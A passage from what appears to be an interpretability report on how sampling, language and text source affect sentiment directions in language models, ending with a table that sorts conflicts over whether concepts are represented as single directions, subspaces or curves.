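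A standard formula estimates how much data would fix this. If two halves agree with cosine *r*, samples *n* times as large should agree with cosine *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), if errors are independent. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about three times as many pairs for the least consistent English result, but 80 times as many for the least consistent Yoruba one, or about 2,400 pairs in each half instead of 30. With the actual sample, two methods that both estimated the same single direction in Yoruba could return almost perpendicular vectors.

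The type of vector also matters. Mean differences agreed between halves better than probe weights did in all 23 combinations of model, language and text-summarising method where the comparison was possible. A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector may therefore partly reflect an unstable probe, as well as the effect of covariance.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the direction represents the right concept. When the researchers averaged activations over all the tokens of each Yoruba text in AfroLlama, a model for African languages, the sentiment directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.94 at one layer. But the sentiment direction there was almost identical to the one separating long texts from short ones (cosine 0.997), so they excluded layers where sentiment and length overlapped too much.

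The source of the text also changed the direction. Directions from Hausa and Yoruba messages written by native speakers had a median cosine of 0.34 with those from human translations of the English messages. Some of this difference is sampling noise, and the two sets of messages also differ in content. Said and colleagues don't claim to know why Yoruba is less consistent. Two possible reasons are that its words split into more tokens and that the models have probably seen less Yoruba text.

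These results show that sampling alone can produce a conflict between two directions. They don't rule out a more complicated shape, because each topic could add its own component to sentiment, as each visual setting seems to do for number. Using more topics would stabilize the average direction in either case. To test the shape, researchers would have to check whether a subspace predicts sentiment on new topics better than one direction fitted to the same data.

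### Sorting the conflicts

The table shows the results of the test for these conflicts and for three from earlier in the report. A bold "No" means that no experiment has varied the shape alone.

| Conflict | What researchers varied | What explains it | How firm is the verdict? | Shape varied alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder atoms steer worse than mean differences | Selection, labels, task, layer and strength | Other choices; both methods add one vector | Firm that selection matters, less so on how much | **No** |
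| A subspace covers a many-valued concept better than one direction | Number of dimensions and position of the centre | Both, but mainly the centre | Moderate, because the sampling works against a line through the origin | Yes, for the number of dimensions |
| A curve and a flat subspace compete to represent the days | Curved or flat shape, and missing days | Shape made little difference once both lacked some days | Moderate, for one concept and one layer per model | Nearly; the sampling differed too |
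| Linear probes fail on the Othello board where non-linear ones succeed | Labels, and type of probe | Both: colour is non-linear and ownership is linear | Firm | Nearly; the non-linear probe was also more flexible |
| A direction for "three" fails in another visual setting | Images and models | The sample and the model; shape remains possible | Firm that the direction often fails to transfer, open on why | **No** |
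| Two samples give different sentiment directions | Topics, language, source of text and type of vector | The sample is enough to explain it | Moderate, from one concept in three languages | **No** |
| A good probe is a poor steering vector | Adjustment for covariance, and texts | Mostly other choices | Moderate for truthfulness, weak for other concepts | **No** |
| A non-linear classifier recovers an erased concept | Type of eraser and classifier | Unclear; the concept's shape and correlated information both fit | Open | **No** |
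| An autoencoder spreads one concept over many atoms | Number of active atoms, encoder design and artificial shapes | Both | Firm for artificial data, open for language models | Only in artificial data |
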